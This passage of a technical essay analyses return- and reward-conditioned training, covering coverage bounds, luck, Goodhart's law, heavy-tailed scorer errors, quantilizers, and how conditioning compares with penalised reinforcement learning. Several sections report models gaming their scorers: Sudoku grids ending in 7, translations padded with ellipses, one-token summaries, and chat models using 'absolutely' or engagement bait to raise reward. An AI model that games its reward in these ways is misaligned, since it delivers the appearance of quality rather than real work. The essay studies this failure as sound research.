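
Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. The safe one always gives a return of 6. The risky one gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average return is 1. The training data contain 500 safe records with a return of 6, about 50 risky records with a return of 10, and about 450 risky records with a return of 0. All the records with a return of 10 show the risky action, so an agent asked for 10 always takes it.

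| Request | Matching records | Safe action chosen | Average return delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (copy the data) | 1,000 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 450 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 500 | 100% | 6.0 |
| At least 6 | 550 | 91% | 5.5 |

Asking for a return of 10 gives the same behavior as asking for 0, and a worse result than copying the data. More data in the same proportions would not help, because failed gambles never appear under the label 10. Returns of 6 and 10 both occur in the data, but only 6 is a reachable target.

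Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this with a similar three-action game. One action always gave a reward of 1, and the other two were gambles that lost on average. Whatever return they requested, the Decision Transformer's average return was never better than −0.02. They also used a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The Decision Transformer won at most 57% of its games, and increasing the training data from 250,000 frames to 5 million made no difference. Another method won 81% after training on the same data.

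### When a requested return is achievable

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a limit on how far the delivered return can fall short of the request. Their theorem supposes unlimited data and a model that has learned the data perfectly. It makes three further assumptions:

1. Coverage: from every starting state, at least a share α of the training records earn exactly the requested return.
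2. Near-determinism: each action has one expected result, and the probability of any other reward or next state is at most ε.
3. A consistent request: after each step, the remaining request equals the previous request minus the reward just received, as in the Decision Transformer.

For a task with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step,

requested return − average return delivered ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

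ε is the chance of a surprise at any one step. Dividing it by α accounts for selecting only the records that reached the requested return. If surprises affect 1% of the records and only 2% of the records reached that return, surprises could account for half of those. The factor is H² because a surprise can happen at any of the H steps and can lower the return by up to H points.

To apply this to the gamble, we divide the payoffs by 10 so that they lie between 0 and 1. There is one step, and ε is 0.1. For a request of 10, α is 0.05 and the bound is 2.2, which is more than the whole range of returns and so guarantees nothing. For a request of 6, α is 0.5 and the bound is 0.4, or 4 of the original points. The theorem therefore guarantees an average of at least 2, while the agent gets 6. The bound loosens quickly as tasks get longer. With ten steps, a surprise rate of 0.1% and a request that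 5% of records met, it allows a shortfall of 2.2 points out of a possible 10.

If outcomes are deterministic, ε and the bound are both zero. The model then delivers any requested return that the data cover, and an operator who knows the best possible return can ask for it.

#### Examples where conditioning fails

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give one-step examples to show that even a little randomness in outcomes can greatly reduce performance. One works like the gamble above, and a more modest request fixes it. In another, the agent can be asked only for success or failure, and neither request works. Suppose action A succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 100 of 1,000 records, and action B succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the other 900. Each action then accounts for 90 successes, so an agent asked for success chooses A half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, rather than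 the 90% it would get by always choosing A.

Coverage can fail even when each action always has the same result. In another of their examples, the first move leads to one of two branches. In the good branch, continuing gives a reward of 1 per step, but the players in the data continue only 10% of the time. In the bad branch, continuing gives 0.5, and the players continue half the time. A return of 3 is much more likely to have come from the bad branch, so asking for 3 usually leads there. Only a return above half the number of steps points to the good branch, and in a 20-step game, fewer than one record in ten billion has such a return. Methods that estimate the value of each move separately avoid this problem because they need examples of individual moves rather than of a whole successful game.

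The researchers then tested coverage with trained networks. They recorded 100 random walks of a point on a plane, with a goal region in the middle, and scored the same walks in three ways. Return-conditioned models did well when the reward rose gradually toward the goal, but poorly when only the goal gave a reward. They never achieved a positive return when a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, because almost any random walk that reached the goal had also spent a long time in the ring.

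Another experiment tested whether a model could join the beginning of one record to the end of another. Some records went from the start toward the top of the plane, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS, the simple network that had matched the Decision Transformer in Emmons and colleagues' work, did this almost as well as the conventional methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely. It bases each action on the whole history, and every history in the data that began at the start continued to the top. This failure limits what we can conclude from Chen and colleagues' graph experiment, where a Decision Transformer did combine pieces of different walks. Language models also condition on everything written so far, so they may have similar trouble joining a good opening from one reply to a good ending from another.

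### Where chance enters text generation

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes text generation in the same terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is always the old text with that token added. The randomness in sampling comes from the model's choice of tokens. A fixed rule always gives the same sequence of tokens the same score, so ε is zero for a single reply scored this way.

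Coverage is still necessary, and the theorem requires it from every starting state. In text generation, each prompt is a starting state. A top label that is common in the data as a whole may never occur with replies to a very hard math problem, and the theorem's guarantee then doesn't apply to that problem. A trained network may generalize from easier problems, but that needs to be tested.

#### Inconsistent scorers

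If the scorer sometimes gives the same reply different marks, the label again depends partly on chance. The company with "good" and "bad" customer replies has this problem, since its reviewers mark even the best of the three replies "good" only 90% of the time. Overall, 30% of the replies in its file are marked "good". When the company asks for "good", reviewers approve 54% of the model's replies. If reviewers always gave the same reply the same mark, they would approve 100%.

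Russo proves that a perfectly trained model of this kind never has a lower success rate than the data it learned from. For a single choice, such as which of the three replies to send, the relative gain is

(standard deviation of the success rates / average success rate)²

where both figures weight each reply by how common it is. Here the standard deviation is 0.268 and the average is 0.30, so the gain is 80%, which takes 30% to 54%. If all the replies have similar success rates, asking for success changes almost nothing. In Russo's example, two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and conditioning raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%.

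The guarantee applies when the label is the outcome the operator cares about. It doesn't cover the request for 10 in the gamble, because "earned exactly 10" is a different goal from a high average return.

#### Users and tools

When a model talks to people or uses software, its tokens alone don't determine what happens next. Paster and colleagues give conversation as an example of a task with uncontrollable randomness. Suppose a support model can either ask a customer what they meant or guess. Asking reliably gets a rating of 6, while guessing gets 10 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Even if only one guess in ten is right, a model conditioned on a rating of 10 will guess every time. Similarly, a coding agent that skips the tests and happens to write working code can get the same label as one that checked its work. The problem is worse in long tasks, because each user message or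 tool result is another chance for something unpredictable to happen.

### Lucky guesses

Chance also enters when the model doesn't know the answer, even if the scoring rule is fixed. For example, a training set might have 800 four-option multiple-choice questions whose answers the model doesn't know. The model guesses in half the training replies and says it doesn't know in the rest.

| Reply | Number | Label | Score |
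|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, right | 100 | "correct" | +1 |
| Guess, wrong | 300 | "wrong" | −1 |
| "I don't know" | 400 | "no answer" | 0 |

The "correct" label appears only on guesses. A model that memorized the 100 right answers could repeat them, but a new question of this kind contains no clue about which option is right, so the model can carry over only the habit of choosing one. Asked for "correct" answers, it guesses every time, is right 25% of the time and scores −0.5 on average. Abstaining would have scored 0, and even copying the data would have scored −0.25.

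Whether the model should guess depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, guessing beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). For example, if the penalty is 3 points, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure, whereas it loses nothing by guessing if there is no penalty.

Using the scores as labels doesn't solve the problem, because asking for +1 still produces guesses and asking for 0 makes the model abstain on questions it could have answered. Russo describes a safer way to turn scores into labels by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 and marking each reply a success with that probability. Right answers always count as successes, abstentions count half the time and wrong answers never do. This gives 100 correct guesses and about 200 abstentions among the successes, so a model asked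 for success abstains two times in three. Its average score is −0.17, which is better than the average in the data but worse than the 0 it would get by always abstaining.

Paster and colleagues remove luck from the label. Their method, ESPER, sorts the training records into groups so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. It then labels each record with its group's average return. In the gamble, the safe records keep the label 6, and all the risky records get the label 1, including those that returned 10. In the game 2048, the method produced win rates from 30% to 80% on request. It needs a reasonable predictive model of the environment, which would be hard to build if the environment is a human user.

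For the quiz, the same idea would label every guess −0.5 and every abstention 0, while answers the model reliably gets right would keep a label near +1. The highest label in the data would then be near +1 for some questions and 0 for others. An operator who always asks for +1 would be requesting a label that doesn't appear in the data for the harder questions.

### Requests outside the data

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained RvS and Decision Transformers on several datasets from simulated walking robots, then requested returns up to and beyond the highest in each dataset. When trained on mostly poor episodes, RvS followed the request until the requested return came close to the dataset's maximum. Past that point its performance dropped sharply, while the Decision Transformer's held steady.

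This stability seems to come from the model ignoring the request. A Decision Transformer receives the requested return as a separate token, and its attention layers can give an unfamiliar token little weight. When Nguyen and colleagues merged the request with the state so that the network could not separate them, its performance also fell quickly for requests outside the range of the data. Steady performance at an extreme requested return is therefore no evidence that the model can achieve that return.

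Conditioning on the highest label can also give poor results when that label occurs in the data, because a rare label gives the model few examples to learn from. For finite data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive a bound on the extra loss that is inversely proportional to the fraction of records with the target return. All else equal, the bound is ten times larger for a return found in 1% of records than for one found in 10%. The part of the bound due to limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving it takes sixteen times as many records.

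Luck also causes problems when the target is very high. Russo constructs a case with 100 actions, of which 99 average 0.5 but usually return close to 0 or close to 1. The last reliably returns about 0.9. Conditioning on returns above a moderately high threshold favors the reliable action. When the threshold is close to 1, the volatile actions exceed it more often than the reliable one does, so conditioning gives a lower average return than the training data.

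How high a target to request depends on the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues, using RvS, got the best results on one walking dataset by requesting 80% of the highest recorded return, and on two others by requesting 100%. The evidence from text is mixed too. Hu and colleagues got the best results by requesting a target far above most of the data, but requesting the maximum complexity and verbosity made the HelpSteer2 model's answers worse.

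#### Training for requests that are too high

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy trains the model more often on records with high returns. It also takes the best 5% of records, raises their stated returns to the dataset's maximum or above, and trains the model to take the actions in those records. An excessive request then leads to behavior like the best in the data. For text, this would mean training the model on its best replies under labels of 10, 11 and 12 as well as their true label of 9. An operator who requested a 12 would still get a 9, so the tracking error would remain, but the quality would not collapse.

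They tested this by requesting an expert's return on nine datasets, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100. The average score for RvS rose from 64.6 to 76.5, and the largest gain on a single dataset was from −0.4 to 40.4. The average for the Decision Transformer, which high requests harm less, rose from 66.7 to 71.9.

#### Sampling a likely high return

Another approach is to let the model propose the target. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one model on 41 Atari games, whose scores differ so much that no single request would suit them all. At each step, their model first predicts a probability for every possible return, R. The program draws a target from these predictions after tilting them toward high returns, using the weight

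P(R) · exp(κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

where R_low and R_high are the ends of the range. With κ at 10, the setting they used, the highest return has its probability multiplied by about 22,000 relative to the lowest. As with Chen and colleagues' weighting toward short paths, a return that the model considers practically impossible remains unlikely. The model then chooses an action for the sampled target.

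The 200-million-parameter model did better than plain imitation of the same data in 31 of the 41 games, though each model had only one training run. Before each reply, a language model could similarly predict which labels are likely for that prompt and sample a high one. It might then choose 9 as the target for an easy question and 6 for a hard one. Yang and colleagues' formula for several rewards also adapts the target, but to the user's priorities rather than the prompt's difficulty.

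This method deals with implausible requests but not with luck. In the gamble, the model would predict returns of 0, 6 and 10 with probabilities of 45%, 50% and 5%. After tilting with κ = 10, it would request 10 about 84% of the time and get an average return of only 1.8. Atari games are nearly deterministic, so the experiment hardly tested this weakness. Labelling records with average returns first, as Paster and colleagues do, would remove 10 from the possible requests.

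### Q-Align DT: training the model to respond

A model can fail to reach a level that the data covers well because the request has too little influence on its output. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, measured this in five existing variants of the Decision Transformer. Using three simulated robots with three datasets each, they requested returns across the benchmark's range in steps of 100 and ran each model 30 times per request. They then computed the root mean squared difference between requested and achieved scores, which measures the typical size of the tracking error and gives large misses more weight.

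Their own method, Q-Align DT, adds a check during training:

1. The model chooses an action for the requested return.
2. The program raises or lowers the request by a random amount, and the model chooses again.
3. A critic, a second network that estimates the return to expect after an action, rates both choices.
4. If the higher request led to the lower-rated action, the difference between the ratings is added to the loss.

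The critic trains alongside the model, using actions the model produces when given target returns somewhat higher than those in the data. Otherwise, its estimates would reflect only the mostly mediocre behavior in the data.

| Model | Tracking error, mean of nine datasets | Tracking error, HalfCheetah medium | Average score on high requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Convformer (DC) | 17.9 | 28.9 | 82.2 |
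| RADT | 18.6 | 25.2 | – |
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 29.2 | 76.2 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 28.9 | 90.3 |
| QT | 34.2 | 28.1 | 89.8 |
| Q-Align DT | 9.0 | 12.4 | 95.2 |

HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot, and its "medium" dataset comes from a moderately skilled agent. A model that scored 50 on every run would have a tracking error of about 29 over requests from 0 to 100. Four of the five existing models had errors within a point of that, which fits Yang and Zhang's observation that the models barely responded to the request on this robot. Some of the error may also come from requests for scores that the dataset doesn't contain.

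QT and QCS scored best of the existing models when asked for a high return, but had the largest tracking errors. Both use a critic to push the model toward the most valuable actions, whatever return is requested. An operator who only wants the maximum might reasonably choose one of them, but a high score at the top setting is a poor guide for anyone who needs intermediate levels.

Q-Align DT had the smallest error on seven of the nine datasets, and RADT had the smallest on the other two. Part of Q-Align DT's advantage came from an extra network layer that makes the request easier for the model to use. In a smaller test, removing that layer raised the mean error from 9.1 to 12.8, still well below the other models' means.

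The added check concerns only the order of the results. A model that always delivered half of what was requested would pass. So would one that ignored the request, because equal ratings incur no penalty. The ordinary training on recorded returns has to make the achieved levels match the requested ones. The results suggest that the check and this training work well together on these tasks, but they don't guarantee accuracy at any particular level.

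Yang and Zhang also used the requested return to control speed. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so requesting a lower return should make it run more slowly. They converted target speeds into requested returns and scored the models on how closely they matched each speed, with 0 being perfect. Q-Align DT scored −142, and the other Decision Transformer variants scored between −755 and −1,299. None of the models had been trained on the speed-matching task.

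All of this evidence comes from control tasks, not from text. The robots receive a reward at every step, which gives the critic plenty to learn from, whereas a scorer usually rates a reply only at the end. The closest case in these experiments is AntMaze, where a robot earns a reward only for reaching its goal, and the method needed extra preparation there to get a reliable critic. SteerLM 2.0 has a similar aim in text, but uses only one set of requested values. Finding out whether a language model responds to the levels in between requires requesting each level and scoring the outputs.

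## Whether a high label means high quality

A model can match every requested label and still produce unacceptable text, because the scorer that assigns the labels makes mistakes. Suppose 90% of the training text is acceptable, and the scorer labels as "good" 95% of the acceptable text and 20% of the unacceptable text. Out of 1,000 texts, 855 acceptable and 20 unacceptable ones get that label, so 2.3% of the text labelled "good" is unacceptable. A model that has learned the data perfectly will produce the same share of unacceptable text when asked for "good".

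Scoring the outputs again with the same scorer won't reveal the problem. If the scorer always gives the same text the same mark, it passes every output and the tracking error is zero, so the 2.3% is all proxy error. The request still helps, because 10% of text generated without a label would be unacceptable. How much it helps depends on the prompt. If only half of the text on a subject were acceptable, the same scorer would pass 475 acceptable and 100 unacceptable texts in 1,000, and 17% of the outputs would be unacceptable.

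Training a model to maximise the pass rate does not reward it for keeping those proportions. Every text that passes earns the same score, so a model that writes only the kind of unacceptable text the scorer wrongly passes does as well as one that writes only acceptable text.

### Mislabelled puzzles

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, planted a small labelling mistake and compared the two kinds of training. They turned Sudoku into a text task in which a small model reads the first cells of a grid and writes the rest. They trained a scorer on 500,000 grids marked valid and 500,000 marked invalid, but 500 of those marked valid were actually invalid. These were the only grids that ended in 7. The scorer classified 99.3% of test grids correctly, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7.

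One generator was trained by next-token prediction on the grids marked valid, which amounts to conditioning on "good". It completed 74.7% of its puzzles correctly. Another was trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the scorer's rating. Its average rating was above 0.8 out of 1, but fewer than 15% of its grids were valid, and about 85% ended in 7.

The comparison gives imitation two advantages. The first generator learned from the original marks, of which one in 1,000 was wrong, and never from the scorer, which had learned a general rule from those few mistakes. Pang and colleagues also set the KL penalty to the strength that gave the highest rating, because they wanted to demonstrate the problem.

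The same thing happened with mistakes that nobody had planted. In a set of translations marked by experts, 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") fell in passages without errors. A scorer trained on those marks learned to give ellipses high scores, and after reinforcement learning more than three-quarters of the translations contained one. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 23.1 to at most 21.0. In another test, a scorer judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, but its training data included no summaries shorter than seven tokens. Over 90% of the trained model's summaries ended up only one or two tokens long.

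### Asking for very high scores

With numerical scores, the proxy error grows with the request. Let V be a text's true quality and X the scorer's error, so that the score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then the expected quality of a text with score u is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u/2

A score of 4 therefore implies an expected true quality of 2. Exceptional texts are so rare that a score of 4 usually comes from a fairly good text and a fairly large upward error. Only about one in 430 texts with that score has a true quality of 4 or more. A perfectly conditioned model asked for a score of 4 produces texts with this same mix of true quality.

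Even an operator who knew this could not get 4 by asking for 8, because only one text in 130 million scores 8 or more, and the training data would almost certainly contain no such texts.

The error may also depend on the quality. A scorer might be too generous to weak answers and too strict with brilliant ones, for instance. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out this case for normal distributions. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If a is the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then at high scores each extra point of score brings

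(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of true quality.

| Variance of quality | Variance of error | Covariance | Quality gained per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

In the last row, the scorer undervalues good text so badly that a higher score means a worse text. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that quality varies more than the error does. Under that assumption, asking for a higher score always brings higher quality. Even then, the correlation between score and quality approaches zero among the highest-scoring texts, so the score barely helps to choose between two texts that both scored very high.

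### Errors that are sometimes enormous

Some scorers may have heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors, though uncommon, occur far more often than under a normal distribution. For example, a reward model might usually err by about a point but add 50 when a text contains a certain odd string. A score of 50 would then almost always mean that the string is present, and would be almost no evidence of quality.

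*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the expected quality of texts scoring above a threshold can fall back to the average of all texts as the threshold rises. This happens when the error in the score is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of quality. In the limit, requesting a high score is then no better than requesting no score. If the error is independent of quality but its tail is light enough, expected quality rises without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

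Whether a scorer's errors are independent of quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed and the scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad text (more than one standard deviation from the average). For ordinary text, its errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all of the highest scores go to ordinary text with large positive errors. Average true quality falls from about 0.74 among texts scoring above 1 to about 0.32 among texts scoring above 4.

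Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches 0 as the threshold rises. With these distributions it approaches 1, because the better ordinary texts need a slightly smaller error in their favor to reach the threshold. This doesn't change their conclusion that average quality never gets far above ordinary, however high the requested label. If the errors were independent, average quality would keep rising with the request.

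To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores of the Llama texts looked roughly normal. An automated search for strings with extreme scores found none high enough to matter. The scores from these two reward models therefore seem to have light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

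Conditioning on high scores would be safe if the scores' errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality, but they probably aren't independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and quality explains why stronger optimisation against small reward models eventually lowered true quality in experiments published by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in 2023.

### When selecting harder makes things worse

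In the examples so far, a stronger request mostly improves quality by less than requested, but it can also lower quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent scoring error that follows a power law, a type of heavy-tailed distribution. As one keeps a smaller share of the top-scoring texts, their average quality first rises and then keeps falling to 0.5, the average of all texts.

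They derive a rule of thumb for this case. If the correlation between score and quality is ρ, keeping less than a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the texts can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that share is about half. With 0.99 it is 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few scorers of text come near. The rule applies only when quality is bounded and the errors follow a power law. When quality also has a power-law tail, the harm in one of their examples begins only around the top one in four million, and with normal errors it doesn't occur.

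When a scorer's errors depend on quality, selecting for high scores can lower quality without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a scorer whose errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have heavier tails for worse texts. As the selected scores rise, expected quality tends to minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case in which quality falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so lighter tails are not a reliable sign of safety.

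#### Finding the turning point

Best-of-N sampling is a convenient way to study this because N directly sets the strength of selection. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 replies resembles conditioning on the top 1%. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that as N grows, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, from rising to falling or from falling to rising.

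This would make the best N easy to find, but the theorem is supposed to cover every bounded measure of quality, and it has a simple counterexample. Suppose the lower-scoring half of texts are useless, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are useful, those between the 90th and 99th are useless because they exploit a flaw in the scorer, and the top 1% are useful. The highest-scoring of three replies is then useful 63% of the time, compared with 29% for the highest-scoring of 25 and 95% for the highest-scoring of 300. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for another type of error also show quality rising, falling and rising again. An operator who tests only a few strengths of selection could miss such a dip.

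In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the simple pattern was common enough to be useful. They trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for true quality, and reversed a quarter of those preferences to imitate disagreement between people. They then used the small models to score 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as N grew, and their method found the peak. In others, the small model's scores conflicted with the larger one's from the start, and the best choice was to make no selection.

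Their method needs a sample of replies with true ratings. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that the optimisation of general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit set on principle. The two positions are compatible. The operator of a chat model can collect ratings at increasing settings and stop when quality falls, unless the first bad outcome is unacceptable or raters can't recognize it.

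### Does conditioning exploit the scorer less?

Several posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argue from three premises that conditioning exploits a scorer's mistakes less than maximising does.

The first is that a conditioned model stays near its training distribution. It learns to imitate highly rated text, so its training doesn't reward inventing a new kind of text just to score well. Highly rated human text also has virtues that the scorer never checks. If careful arguments tend to be correct, then asking for text that looks carefully argued also makes the text more likely to be correct. Directly maximising the score might produce text that only looks carefully argued.

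The second premise is that the operator can limit the degree of selection by requesting a score that people regularly reach. Text with that score is less likely to depend on a flaw in the scorer than text with the highest score anyone could find.

The third concerns quantilizers, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of some trusted distribution of actions. Since it only discards actions and rescales the rest, it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any kind of harm, whether or not anyone has thought of it,

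expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm under the trusted distribution) / q

The same limit applies to a perfectly conditioned model, where q is the share of the training texts that carry the requested label. If one training text in 100,000 contains dangerous advice and the operator requests a label that 1% of the texts carry, at most one output in 1,000 will contain dangerous advice. In the 90% example, where 87.5% of texts are labelled "good", an error can become at most about 1.14 times as common as in the training data. The limit is weak for rare labels, and it does not measure the average quality of the outputs.

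#### Penalised reinforcement learning

Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, doubts that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is worse than filtering outputs. In the comments, Buck points out that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also just reweights the original model's outputs, and sees no general reason for it to exploit the scorer more than best-of-N does. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* proves the reweighting result. It attributes the loss of variety in training without the penalty to the objective itself, which would put all the probability on the best-scoring text even if the scorer were perfect.

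However, the two reweightings can differ greatly, because only the penalised method takes the size of a score into account. For example, a scorer might give a million replies scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and mistakenly give 1,000 to ten other replies that are worthless. The penalised method weights each reply by exp(score / penalty weight).

| Method | Share of worthless replies | Average score of the others |
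|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.001% | 50 |
| Conditioning on a score of at least 99 | 0.1% | 99.5 |
| Conditioning on a score of at least 99.99 | 9% | almost 100 |
| Maximising, penalty weight 100 | 11% | 58 |
| Maximising, penalty weight 50 | 99.9% | 66 |
| Maximising, penalty weight 1, scores capped at 100 | 0.1% | 99 |

With capped scores, the penalised method does as well as conditioning on the top 1%, but without a cap it comes to produce mostly worthless replies before it has improved the others much. Reinforcement learning can therefore gain much of the supposed advantage of conditioning if the developer caps the scores. Kwa and colleagues also say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, though they warn that a cap can cause other distortions when huge gains and losses are real, as in stock trading. Conditioning can also produce more worthless replies when pushed too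 far, since raising the threshold from 99 to 99.99 makes them about 90 times as common and barely improves the others.

#### Repeated rounds

Quark and many later methods sample from the top label, score the results and train again. This restores much of the optimization pressure that a single round of conditioning avoids. In the example, if each round keeps the top 1% of the previous round's outputs, worthless replies make up 0.1% after the first round, 10% after the second and 100% after the third. The quantilizer limit still keeps each round from raising their share more than 100-fold, but the increases compound across rounds.

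A relative label, such as "top fifth", causes this growth. If the label instead means "at least 99" in every round, all first-round outputs already qualify for it, and a perfectly trained model doesn't change in later rounds. Another remedy is to keep some of the original data in every round, which slows the growth but may not stop it. If the label means "top fifth" and half the pool is always original data, the worst-case increase per round falls from five times to about two and a half times.

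The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites an experiment in which a model repeatedly revised its text to suit an evaluating model. The evaluator's score kept rising while the true quality of the text fell.

#### Behavior far from the data

The premise about the training distribution holds only if the model has learned that distribution well. A real network learns it approximately, and least accurately where examples are scarce, as with rare labels and unusual prompts. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a model asked for a score of −5 turned a question about time management into a programming task. A strange prompt might likewise produce text unlike anything in the data, whatever the label. The limit of 1/q, which holds for the ideal model, therefore can't be assumed for a trained one.

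### Tests on language models

Models trained with reinforcement learning exploit their scorers when they can. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers trained models with a deliberately fake reward and counted how many outputs contained the word "absolutely". Models that reason before answering began to exploit the reward sooner than models that answer directly, but both kinds ended close to the maximum. With a genuine reward model, the models developed a subtler habit of using bait to keep the user engaged. The researchers did not train a conditioned model for comparison.

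There is much less evidence that conditioning does better. The Sudoku experiment supports the first premise, but its generator was tiny and had only one task. Quark lost less fluency than PPO, which suggests that it stayed closer to ordinary text. However, human raters judged their outputs equally non-toxic on familiar prompts.

In two comparisons, however, the conditioned model scored better with its own scorer than with an independent one. In the summarization experiment with ALT, Quark beat PPO according to the reward model that had supplied the labels but lost to it according to GPT-4. Rewards-in-Context likewise fell far behind MAESTRO, which uses reinforcement learning, when Lee, Cho and Park switched to new reward models.

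Both conditioned models had gone through repeated rounds of sampling, so these results aren't evidence against a single round of conditioning on a moderate label. But they suggest that the methods people use lack the protection claimed in the argument. The scorers also gave high scores to different qualities, and some of the gap may come from that difference rather than from exploitation.

The premise about limited selection has better support, though mainly from best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues found that moderate selection can beat strong selection. Buck notes that in the 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the relation between a reward model's score and true quality was similar for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moved further from the original model to reach the same score. If the similarity extends to conditioned models, the strength of the request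 matters more than the choice of method.

A simple experiment would settle more of this. Researchers would train a conditioned model and a penalised reinforcement learning model from the same starting point and with the same scorer, without repeated sampling for the conditioned model. They would then choose settings where both models have the same average score and ask people to compare the outputs.

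### Comparing slopes

An operator can test whether a particular model's labels reflect quality by requesting several levels for the same prompts and having the outputs rated by the scorer that labelled the training data, an independent scorer, and human raters. The human raters should see the outputs in random order and without the requested level, since knowing it may bias their ratings. All three sets of ratings need a common scale, which the operator can set by first having both scorers and the human raters rate the same sample of texts.

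The raters should also judge some training texts from each level, held out from training. A perfectly conditioned model would produce outputs exactly as good as the training texts with the same label. If the outputs are worse, the model is doing more than inheriting the scorer's mistakes. These figures are invented to show the pattern:

| Requested level | Labelling scorer | Independent scorer | Raters, outputs | Raters, training texts |
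|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Slope | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

The slope is the average gain in rating for each extra point requested. The model follows its labels closely, with a slope of 0.90. The raters' slope for the training texts is only 0.45, so even a model that matched those texts perfectly would gain less than half a point of quality per point requested. The raters' slope for the outputs is 0.26. Up to level 6, the outputs match the training texts, and the shortfall comes from the scorer's mistakes. Above level 6, the outputs fall below the training texts, so the trained model is making those mistakes more common. The remedy for inherited mistakes is a better scorer, while amplified mistakes call for a lower request, fewer rounds of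 sampling or more training examples at the top levels.

A single slope can hide a decline at the highest levels. Here the raters' marks peak at level 8, but an operator who relied on the overall upward trend would choose level 10. The independent scorer's results don't show the decline either. Two automatic scorers may share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, particularly if they were trained on similar data. Human raters have weaknesses too. Hu and colleagues' raters had no instructions to judge accuracy. If the declared target includes accuracy, raters need those instructions, as well as the time and knowledge to check it.

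Earlier work has done parts of this check. Dong and colleagues' toxicity test of SteerLM compared several requested levels using a scorer that had not supplied the labels, and found only a slight slope. The closest recent case is Lee, Cho and Park's rescoring of MAESTRO, although their prompts set weights rather than levels. On one dataset, the slope for harmlessness changed sign in the upper half of the range when independent scorers replaced the original ones. No one seems to have published a version for a conditioned language model in 2025 or 2026 that combines requested quality levels, an independent scorer and raters who don't know the request.

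## Measuring how closely outputs follow the request

Measuring tracking error takes only the scorer that labelled the training data, so an operator can run this test before paying for human raters. The procedure is the same for almost any adjustable setting:

1. Choose a grid of levels to request, and fix it before seeing any results.
2. Collect prompts that played no part in training or in choosing settings, and use the same ones at every level.
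3. Generate several outputs per prompt at each level and score them all.
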